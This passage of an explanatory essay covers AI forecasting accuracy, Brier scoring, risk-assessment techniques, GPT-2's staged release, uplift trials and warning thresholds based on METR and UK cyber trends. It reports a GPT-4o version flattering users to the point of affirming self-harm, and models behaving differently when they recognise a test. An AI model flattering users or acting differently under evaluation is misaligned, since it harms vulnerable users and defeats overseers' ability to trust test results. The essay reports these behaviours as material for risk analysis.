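A revision shows that forecasters changed their minds, but not that the new date is more accurate than the old one. Nobody can check that until the event happens or the date passes. A revision also doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was unreasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and is waiting for a report on new results. Good results would raise her forecast to 70%, bad results would lower it to 30%, and she thinks each is equally likely. Her forecast is certain to change, but 50% is correct for now because it is the average of her two possible later forecasts. If she expected that average to be 60%, her forecast should already be 60%.

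A good forecaster's revisions should therefore be hard to predict. A long run of changes in one direction suggests the forecaster is reacting too slowly to evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later, then moved them earlier several times during 2026. It may have reacted slowly, or there may have been a series of real surprises. The 4% figure is better evidence of error, because the group had put a probability on something that then seemed to happen. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, that error will shrink.

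### Where the errors come from

One cause is that nobody knows the path from a capability to a harm. For Hinton's prediction about radiologists to come true, software had to read scans well, hospitals had to trust it to work alone, and they then had to employ fewer radiologists instead of ordering more scans. If a forecaster in 2016 had given these steps hypothetical chances of 90%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the previous steps had happened, the harm would have had only an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4), even though the capability was very likely.

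A forecast can also be too low because forecasters overlook one way the event could happen. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. A model could qualify for "high" by creating a truly new threat, which many forecasters thought unlikely, or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. OpenAI did raise the rating. The change reflected the company's judgement of what its model could do and did not require anyone to have been harmed.

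Forecasters also do badly when there are no comparable past cases. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each. Mathematicians have not fully checked it, and doing so may take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had supposed that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas, but he had no earlier case to help him judge how different.

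Because of the evaluation gap, even an accurate forecast of a test result may be a poor guide to real use. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research on which human experts score 1, Epoch AI's forecasters predicted a score of 1.1 for the end of 2025, and the result was 1.13. Epoch AI warns that this does not mean AI can automate research, because the test's tasks give quick, clear feedback and real projects involve millions of lines of code. The same difficulty affects the grading of the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up that AI gave programmers was only 17% of what the scenario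 had predicted. One of the graders replies that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the scenario's figures.

Adoption can be much slower or faster than forecasters expect. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that web browsers run by AI agents have struggled to attract users, and that selling Walmart's goods through ChatGPT gave disappointing results. Yet about half of Walmart's app users have tried the chatbot inside the app. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

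A forecast also depends on who makes it. The AI Digest, which ran the survey that Epoch AI scored, recruited people mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Hospital managers might have given very different answers. However, the people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later.

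Some forecasters also have money or a reputation at stake. AI companies may attract investors by predicting rapid progress, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the companies' leaders were predicting. By Todd's scoring, though, the leaders were closer to the truth than the experts. Other firms may have an interest in doubting rapid progress. Good Judgment, which sells predictions by human superforecasters, disputed FRI's summary of a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform superforecasters by 2028. The firm argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report differed greatly from the summary. By July 2026, an FRI analysis suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times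 article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster's interest is a good reason to check a forecast, but it does not show in which direction the forecast is wrong.

Finally, many predictions are too vague to check. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to infer what would count as success from several of the company's statements before arguing that the prediction will probably fail. Even a precise question can become unanswerable. Epoch AI's forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. Predictions of harm are particularly hard to check because nobody systematically counts most harms, as Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) notes.

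### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers in banks, power stations and government offices might fail at the turn of the century, and organisations spent heavily on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated. Sceptics added that countries which had spent much less also had few serious failures. Defenders replied that those countries used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

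Settling such a dispute requires finding out what would have happened without the repairs. An engineer can take an unrepaired copy of a program, set its clock forward and see whether it fails. If, in a hypothetical test, 60 of 100 unrepaired programs fail and only 3 of 100 repaired ones do, the repairs prevented about 57 failures per 100 programs. Whether the warning was accurate depends on how serious those failures would have been. If most of the programs would only have printed the wrong year on a letter, the engineers identified a real fault but overestimated its danger.

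The ozone layer is a clearer case, although nobody can observe what would have happened without the phase-out of CFCs. Molina and Rowland warned about these chemicals and identified a mechanism that other scientists could test. By the mid-1980s researchers had found severe ozone loss over Antarctica, so the damage was already visible when governments agreed in 1987 to phase CFCs out. After the phase-out removed the cause, chlorine in the upper atmosphere began to fall and the ozone layer started to recover.

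Anyone who defends a failed prediction as a prevented harm has to show that people acted, that the action could have worked, and that things went worse where nobody acted. Hinton's prediction fails the first test because hospitals kept hiring radiologists, so they cannot have avoided a glut by following his advice.

Forecasters can make their predictions easier to judge by saying beforehand what they expect with and without action. Lifland and colleagues do this in part. They forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they also call for such a slowdown. If companies pause and no such system appears, the forecast will be neither confirmed nor refuted. But unless the group says in advance how long a pause must be to count as substantial, it could later excuse a wrong forecast by pointing to a minor delay.

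Even a clear conditional forecast may not show whether a policy works. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes asking what will happen if a policy is adopted from asking what the policy will cause. If governments restrict AI mainly when it already looks dangerous, a forecaster could correctly expect more accidents in years with restrictions than in years without them, even if every restriction reduced accidents.

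### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

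Squaring rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but announces *p*. By her own lights, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She cannot change the last term, so she does best by stating the probability she believes, which makes the first term zero. If she believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive, she worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, the score she would get by answering 50% to every question.

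Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, which scores about 0.95, and experts gave it 8.6%, which scores about 0.84. Both scores are very poor, but they cover only one question. Epoch AI's forecasters gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy would rise. All three ratings rose, which gives scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company in one year are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill.

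A fair test of forecasting requires many questions whose answers nobody could have known in advance. Zhang and Tetlock helped build ForecastBench, which regularly generates 1,000 questions about future events and compares AI systems with people. In an early set of results, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Scores are comparable only on similar questions, because anyone can get an excellent score on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise.

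### Rare and severe events

The Brier score is little help in judging forecasts of the dangers that worry people most. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% each year, and that one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Lower scores are better, and in a year without a catastrophe the first forecaster scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001. There is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of ten such years in a row, after which the forecaster who understated the danger tenfold would have the better record.

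If two forecasters put the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 0.1%, and a catastrophe happens in one of the next ten years, their accuracy scores will be nearly the same. Their Brier scores, which average the squared errors of their forecasts, would be about 0.098 and 0.100, although a government might prepare very differently for a 1% risk than for a 0.1% risk. The score also ignores severity, so a missed disaster counts the same as a missed product launch. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. House fires are rare too, but insurers can estimate their risk from the records of thousands of similar houses, while people forecasting a global catastrophe have no records from similar worlds.

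The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers losses from cybercrime and smaller AI disasters as well as a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Forecasts of the smaller events should be easier to score, but accuracy on them may not carry over to the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, the institute's researchers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction.

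## Assessing a line of research before any harm appears

A new line of research has no accident record, but an assessor can still split a feared outcome into smaller steps and look for evidence about each one. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess a system's risks before releasing it, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training it.

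### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose a university group invents a way to copy anyone's voice from five seconds of speech, and a panel meets to assess the work before publication. The example and its numbers are made up. The panel could proceed as follows.

1. State the result and what it newly makes possible. Older software needed ten minutes of clean recording, which a criminal could find for a politician but rarely for a pensioner. Now a voicemail greeting is enough. The panel should assess that difference, and leave out harm that people could already do without the new method.
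2. List who could use it, and how. The list might include people who have lost their speech, film studios, fraud gangs and abusive former partners. For each, the panel notes what they want and what they still lack, such as money or technical skill. Ordinary customers belong on the list too, because slow harms often come from a product's intended use.
3. Write each path to harm as a chain of steps, ending in an outcome that someone could check. "Fraud gets worse" is too vague. "Within five years, criminals use cloned voices to steal more than £100 million from bank customers in a single year" is clear enough.
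4. Find evidence for each step. Researchers can measure how often listeners mistake the copy for the real person, and banks know whether they accept a voice as proof of identity. Where the panel finds no evidence, it writes "guess".
5. Estimate a range for each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.
6. Name what would change the estimate. If the largest banks stopped accepting voices as proof of identity, the panel would lower it. If a free app appeared, the panel would raise it.
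7. Set a date for looking again, and name any event that would bring the date forward. The panel might choose twelve months, or the day somebody releases a working app if that comes sooner.

A chain of steps suits harms that happen as events, but not harms that accumulate, such as people gradually losing trust in phone calls from relatives, because these don't occur at a single moment. For an accumulating harm, the panel would estimate how large the change might be and how fast it might grow. It would also need a baseline, such as a survey of how many people would currently act on an urgent call from a family member.

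### Multiplying the steps

For the bank fraud path, the panel gives a 0.5 chance that someone releases an easy-to-use version of the software. If that happens, it gives a 0.4 chance that organised criminals adopt it, then 0.3 that large banks still accept voices as proof of identity, and finally 0.1 that thefts exceed £100 million in a year. The chance of the whole path is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

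If the panel finds five independent paths, each with a 0.6% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.994⁵, or about 3%.

These figures look more precise than they are. Each of the four estimates might be half or double the true value. The path's real chance would be about 0.04% if all four were double the true values, and 9.6% if all four were half. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, so four errors of a factor of 2 typically combine into a factor of about 4. A fairer range for the path's chance is therefore 0.15% to 2.4%.

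Leaving out a path always makes the total too low. If the panel missed a sixth path with a 5% chance, the true total would be about 7.8%, and the five paths it studied would account for less than half of that. Adding detail can also make the total too low. If the panel added four steps to the bank fraud chain and gave each a probability of 0.8 because anything higher felt rash, its estimate would fall from 0.6% to 0.25%. If those steps were nearly certain, the estimate should have stayed close to 0.6%.

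The most deceptive error is to estimate dependent steps separately. Suppose the panel ignored the instruction to assume that earlier steps had happened, and estimated each step by itself. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to turn out careless or careful about voice cloning.

| Step | Careless world | Careful world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone releases an easy-to-use version | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
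| Criminals adopt it | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Banks still accept voices | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Thefts exceed £100 million in a year | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| All four happen | 5.04% | 0.004% | 2.5% |

The averages in the table match the panel's original figures, but the chance of all four steps happening is 2.5%, about four times what the panel gets by multiplying the averages. The chance is higher because carelessness makes all the steps more likely together. Dependence between steps can also lower the combined chance, for instance if the first thefts lead banks to drop voice checks.

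Paths can also depend on each other. If all five paths begin with the same release of easy-to-use software, their combined chance is still about 2.9%, but it rises to 5.9% if someone releases the software and falls to zero if nobody does. Preventing that release would therefore block all five. The panel can use the chain to find the points where intervention would do most good, even though it could not defend a distinction as fine as 0.6% versus 1%.

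### Choosing a technique

Koessler and Schuett review ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Eight of them could help the panel in the made-up example.

| What the panel needs | Technique | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paths nobody has considered | Scenario analysis | Describe a future in which every phone can clone voices, and look for what goes wrong |
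| Causes of a harm it already fears | Fishbone method | Start from the £100 million loss and keep asking how it might occur |
| Neglected kinds of harm | Risk typology | Work through a standard list that covers deliberate misuse, accidents and effects of competition |
| A number where there are no records | Delphi technique | Ask fraud investigators for separate estimates, share their reasons, then ask again |
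| Links between steps | Cross-impact analysis | Ask how likely banks are to drop voice checks if criminals adopt the software |
| Gaps in the defences | Bow tie analysis | Draw the fraud in the middle, with its causes and preventive measures on one side and its consequences and remedies on the other |
| Safeguards that fail in combination | System-theoretic process analysis | Ask how each bank check could work as designed and the theft still succeed |
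| An order of priority | Risk matrix | Place each path on a grid of likelihood and severity |

Scenario analysis suits the earliest stage, when a panel has little data and its main worry is overlooking a way the research could lead to harm. It does not produce a probability, and a vivid scenario can seem likely just because it is vivid. The panel should therefore write several scenarios, including a dull one in which the software changes very little.

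The Delphi technique is a form of structured expert judgement. A facilitator puts the same question to each expert privately, circulates the answers and reasons without names, and invites everyone to revise. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior investigator to contradict a famous professor. But experts can agree and still be wrong, as the low forecasts of AI performance at the Mathematical Olympiad showed.

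The methods from other industries work best on a system with known parts and known safeguards. Engineers at a nuclear plant can often look up a valve's failure rate, but no table of failure rates exists for a new AI method. Fault trees and event trees are diagrams of how failures branch and combine. Koessler and Schuett also doubt that these diagrams alone can deal with catastrophic AI risks, because those risks involve economic and political forces as well as faulty components. The same objection applies to the panel's chain. Koessler and Schuett recommend combining several techniques, but say that even the combination can't replace testing what an AI system can do.

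A controlled trial is a good way to test a step that depends on what people can do with a tool. It gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive. The tool also has to exist first, so the panel could run a trial with a prototype of the voice software but not with a mathematical result that nobody has yet turned into a program.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried to make this kind of assessment a normal part of publishing by requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 statements in *AI Ethics Statements*. The statements averaged 169 words, and in 10% of papers the researchers effectively declined to write one, usually by saying that it did not apply. A quarter of theory papers did this, compared with 1% of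 papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

The statements leaned positive. The average statement used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. Some researchers took the task very seriously. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

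*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 statements. About 64% mentioned who might be affected, but only 10.3% mentioned when, and those rarely went beyond saying that effects would be immediate or long-term. A reader who wanted to check the predictions would usually not know when to do it. Most of the statements also seemed to have been written at the end of the project, when it was too late to change the research, partly because the conference announced the requirement after many teams had done most of their work.

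Researchers had little reason to write better statements. The conference told them it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. They also had little official guidance. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which included a question about whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, but the organisers allowed one extra page for it and other new requirements. Ashurst and colleagues think one year with so little guidance was too short to judge what impact statements could achieve. They also note that the change made researchers' views of harm harder to track, because researchers could now discuss harm anywhere in a paper.

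### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried assessing one piece of research over several months. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and abuse. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

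*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released its model in four sizes: 124 million parameters, or weights, in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI's staff and outside partners studied three questions that correspond to steps on a path to harm.

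OpenAI monitored online forums and found some discussion of misusing the model, mostly among people with little technical understanding. The company attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, and by May there was less of it. OpenAI found few explicit plans and no clear sign of people sharing malicious code, but it could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing.

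To test whether readers would believe the model's fake news articles, researchers at Cornell University picked the best ones and showed them to people. Readers found articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking found a smaller improvement between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This suggested that the final release would add less danger than the one before it.

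By November OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest version's writing, but such a detector is less useful when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 posts on a website is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in every six flagged posts would be written by people.

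OpenAI also learned that a delay can achieve little when others are doing the same research, because withholding a model no longer prevents misuse once someone else publishes an equivalent one. Students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest version. A student in Munich also copied it, but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such projects had got.

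Nine months without visible misuse was reasonable evidence about amateurs in 2019 but much weaker evidence about the long run, when Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected misuse to require less skill. OpenAI was also judging its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

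Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secret. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to publish the weights afterward. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Tests before release

Developers now rely mainly on testing a model's capabilities before release. They compare the results with thresholds to inform decisions about safeguards and access. A model that crosses a threshold may need stronger safeguards or may be too dangerous to release. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes these tests as almost universal but very uneven in rigour. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff from AI companies, government institutes and universities.

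A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but failing to find a danger does not show that there is none. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how far a version of GPT-4o would go to please its users, and the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Testers sometimes try to uncover more of a model's abilities by undoing its training to refuse harmful requests, giving it extra tools or slightly altering its weights. But a model may still behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's real behaviour matched its developers' intentions.

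Developers therefore know most about the start of each path to harm, which is what a model can do. The Singapore Consensus says that research greatly under-emphasises the later effects on society. It also says that structured techniques like those used in nuclear safety are not yet common in AI, three years after Koessler and Schuett recommended them. A developer can connect the steps with a *safety case*, in which it argues from stated assumptions and evidence that a system is safe. Outsiders can then challenge a particular step instead of the overall verdict.

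### A trial with 153 novices

An *uplift study* measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Such studies can show, before any harm occurs, whether people are able to use the abilities a model has shown in tests. According to the Singapore Consensus, some models have outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols, but a beginner may be unable to use expert advice.

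Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core of the work. The tasks represented skills that a beginner might need to misuse biology. Of the participants, 77 were chosen at random to have access to AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety filters, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

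Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so the result is weak evidence that AI was useless.

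Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though they put the probability that it helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance. Participants with AI also tended to get further, and more of them than of the participants without AI completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

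An assessor should be careful about multiplying the 1.42 across tasks. Doing so for three tasks would suggest that AI made people almost three times as likely to finish all of them, but the model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying can mislead because AI helped more with some tasks than others, and because a person who succeeds at one task may be more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI.

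The result describes one group of people using mid-2025 models. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and more recent tools combine models with specialised biological data. People are also changing, and more practised users might get more out of the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, and argue that policy on biological risks needs continual testing. By July 2026, according to the Singapore Consensus, several developers could no longer use their own tests to rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Those tests do not contradict the trial, because they did not measure how much beginners achieve in a laboratory, but the trial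 cannot show that the newer models are safe.

The participants who used only the internet provide a baseline for a later trial with the same tasks and newer models. Anyone planning that trial should measure the time between the trials from August 2025, when the participants finished, because the results were already six months old when Hong and colleagues published them.

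## Choosing warning signs and thresholds in advance

Suppose a research team repeats Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with newer models and finds that beginners with AI now finish the core tasks three times as often as beginners without it. Officials who had never discussed such a result would have to decide whether it was alarming while developers with a product to sell argued that it was not. If they had chosen the trial as a warning sign, they would already have agreed what result called for action and who had to act.

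### From a feared outcome to a sign

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to find early warning signs of transformative progress in AI, which it calls canaries after the birds miners carried underground to warn of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone ask experts which advances would have to come before a given outcome, then draw the answers as a causal graph, with arrows from each advance to the ones it makes possible. An advance with many arrows leading out of it is a good canary because progress on it helps make several others possible. They illustrated the method with harmful effects of language models and with progress towards machines of broadly human ability. They hoped that early warnings would also give the public time to influence how a technology develops.

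The made-up panel on voice cloning could derive a sign in six steps. The details here are invented too.

1. Start from the feared outcome, here the theft of more than £100 million in a year with cloned voices.
2. Work backwards to the capabilities it needs. The software has to copy a voice from a short recording, keep up a live conversation in that voice, and make thousands of calls without a person supervising each one.
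3. Pick a capability that must come first. Thousands of unsupervised calls are useless until the software can get through one, so live conversation comes earlier. Criminals would also need it to impersonate a customer's relatives.
4. Define a test. Every three months, testers use the best software that anyone can obtain to make 200 calls to bank staff who have agreed to take part, and count how many calls pass the voice check.
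5. Fix a threshold, such as 20 passes out of 200.
6. Name who responds. The banking regulator has 60 days to stop banks accepting a voice as the only proof of identity.

The third step is the hardest. A capability that appears earlier leaves more time to respond but gives more false alarms, because many developments will reach it and never lead to harm. The panel may also be wrong about which capabilities the harm requires. For example, criminals could hire people to do the talking and use software only to change their voices. The thefts would then begin before the test detected anything. For each sign, the panel should therefore ask how the harm could happen without it.

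### Monitoring by governments

Whittlestone and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a related proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. Their example is bias in face recognition. A 2018 project called Gender Shades tested products from several companies and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to conduct such audits continuously rather than occasionally. They also proposed tracking research papers, benchmark scores, reported harms, and who controls the computing power, data and talent that AI needs.

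They predicted that without such monitoring, products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws, and private companies would pay for measurements that suited them. Several governments have since built some capacity for this monitoring. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests models, the European Union has an AI Office, and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre's position was still weak in October 2025, when Transformer's *A deal not worth making* called for legislation to authorise it formally. The same newsletter introduced an article by three leaders of the International AI Safety Report, who said they had needed to issue an early update because AI was moving too fast for an annual report.

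Governments still depend heavily on outside help. METR, a non-profit, works with the British institute and gives technical assistance to the European office, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to a company's internal work. This now looks like a serious limitation, because a government following that plan would miss a model that a company uses only for its own research. Three such models mattered in METR's study of Anthropic.

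### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task it can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the AI system attempt the same tasks. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours may therefore fail at many tasks that take people five hours, and may itself work for more or less time than that.

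According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR noted at the time that growth might have been faster since 2024, but it had only six data points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the original chart at four months.

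By early 2026 the test was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. An official who had set a threshold at 24 hours could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

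A made-up example shows why the estimates become so uncertain. Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours. If it solves 7 of 10 such tasks, its odds are 7 to 3, and they fall to even at 16 × 7/3, or about 37 hours. If it solves 8, the estimate is 64 hours, and if it solves 9, it is 144 hours. Two lucky successes would make the system look almost four times as capable. All three estimates also assume that the odds keep halving at the same rate beyond 16 hours, where there is no data.

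In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November it published an expanded set of tests, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

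These results support part of Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests with automatic marking favour tidy problems, and that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. METR has found similar growth rates on nine other benchmarks, including mathematics and self-driving, but these are also benchmarks rather than measurements of staff work. An assessor can treat a long horizon as a sign that a capability may be close, but the horizon alone is poor evidence that a company can hand its work over to AI.

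### A faster cyber trend and the time left to prepare

The UK AI Security Institute similarly measures hacking ability by the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute reported that the latest models had exceeded the faster trend.

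Such a revision can change a government's plans even if the danger level stays the same. Suppose that level is 16 times the current one, or four doublings away. The government has 32 months to prepare if each doubling takes 8 months, but about 19 if each takes 4.7 months, and less if models stay above the trend.

The warning threshold must be low enough for the response to be ready before the measure reaches the dangerous level. If preparation takes *L* months and the measure doubles every *D* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during preparation, so the threshold must be set at 1/2^(*L*/*D*) of the dangerous level. With 18 months of preparation, that is about 1/23 of the dangerous level if the measure doubles every 4 months, or about 1/6 if it doubles every 7 months.

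The last column below supposes, purely for illustration, that danger begins at a time horizon of 1,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth during 18 months | Level at which the alarm must sound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23-fold | 44 hours |
| 4.7 months | 14-fold | 70 hours |
| 7 months | 6-fold | 168 hours |
| 8 months | 4.8-fold | 210 hours |

A planner who assumed a doubling time of 7 months would set the alarm at 168 hours. If the true doubling time were 4 months, the dangerous level would arrive about 10 months after the alarm, with preparations little more than half finished. Infrequent testing can shorten the notice further. If the test is run only every six months, the measure may cross the alarm level just after one test, and nobody will notice until the next. To be sure of 18 months' notice, the planner has to set the alarm 24 months ahead of the dangerous level. At 4 months per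 doubling, that puts the alarm at 1/64 of the dangerous level, or about 16 hours. METR's task set stopped giving reliable results at about that level in May 2026.

Nobody knows the dangerous level well, but even a large error in estimating it has a limited effect on how much time the planner has. If danger began at 250 hours instead of 1,000, the planner would have two fewer doublings to prepare, or 8 months less at the fastest rate in the table. An error in the doubling time can take away as much time, but it is easier to correct because each new model provides another data point.

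Preparation may also take longer than 18 months. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick argues that it takes years to build research capacity and credible systems of evaluation. But some failures happen too fast for people to respond once they start. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices that lasted about 36 minutes. A warning sign for such a failure helps only if it prompts somebody to install safeguards beforehand.

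### OpenAI's cyber levels

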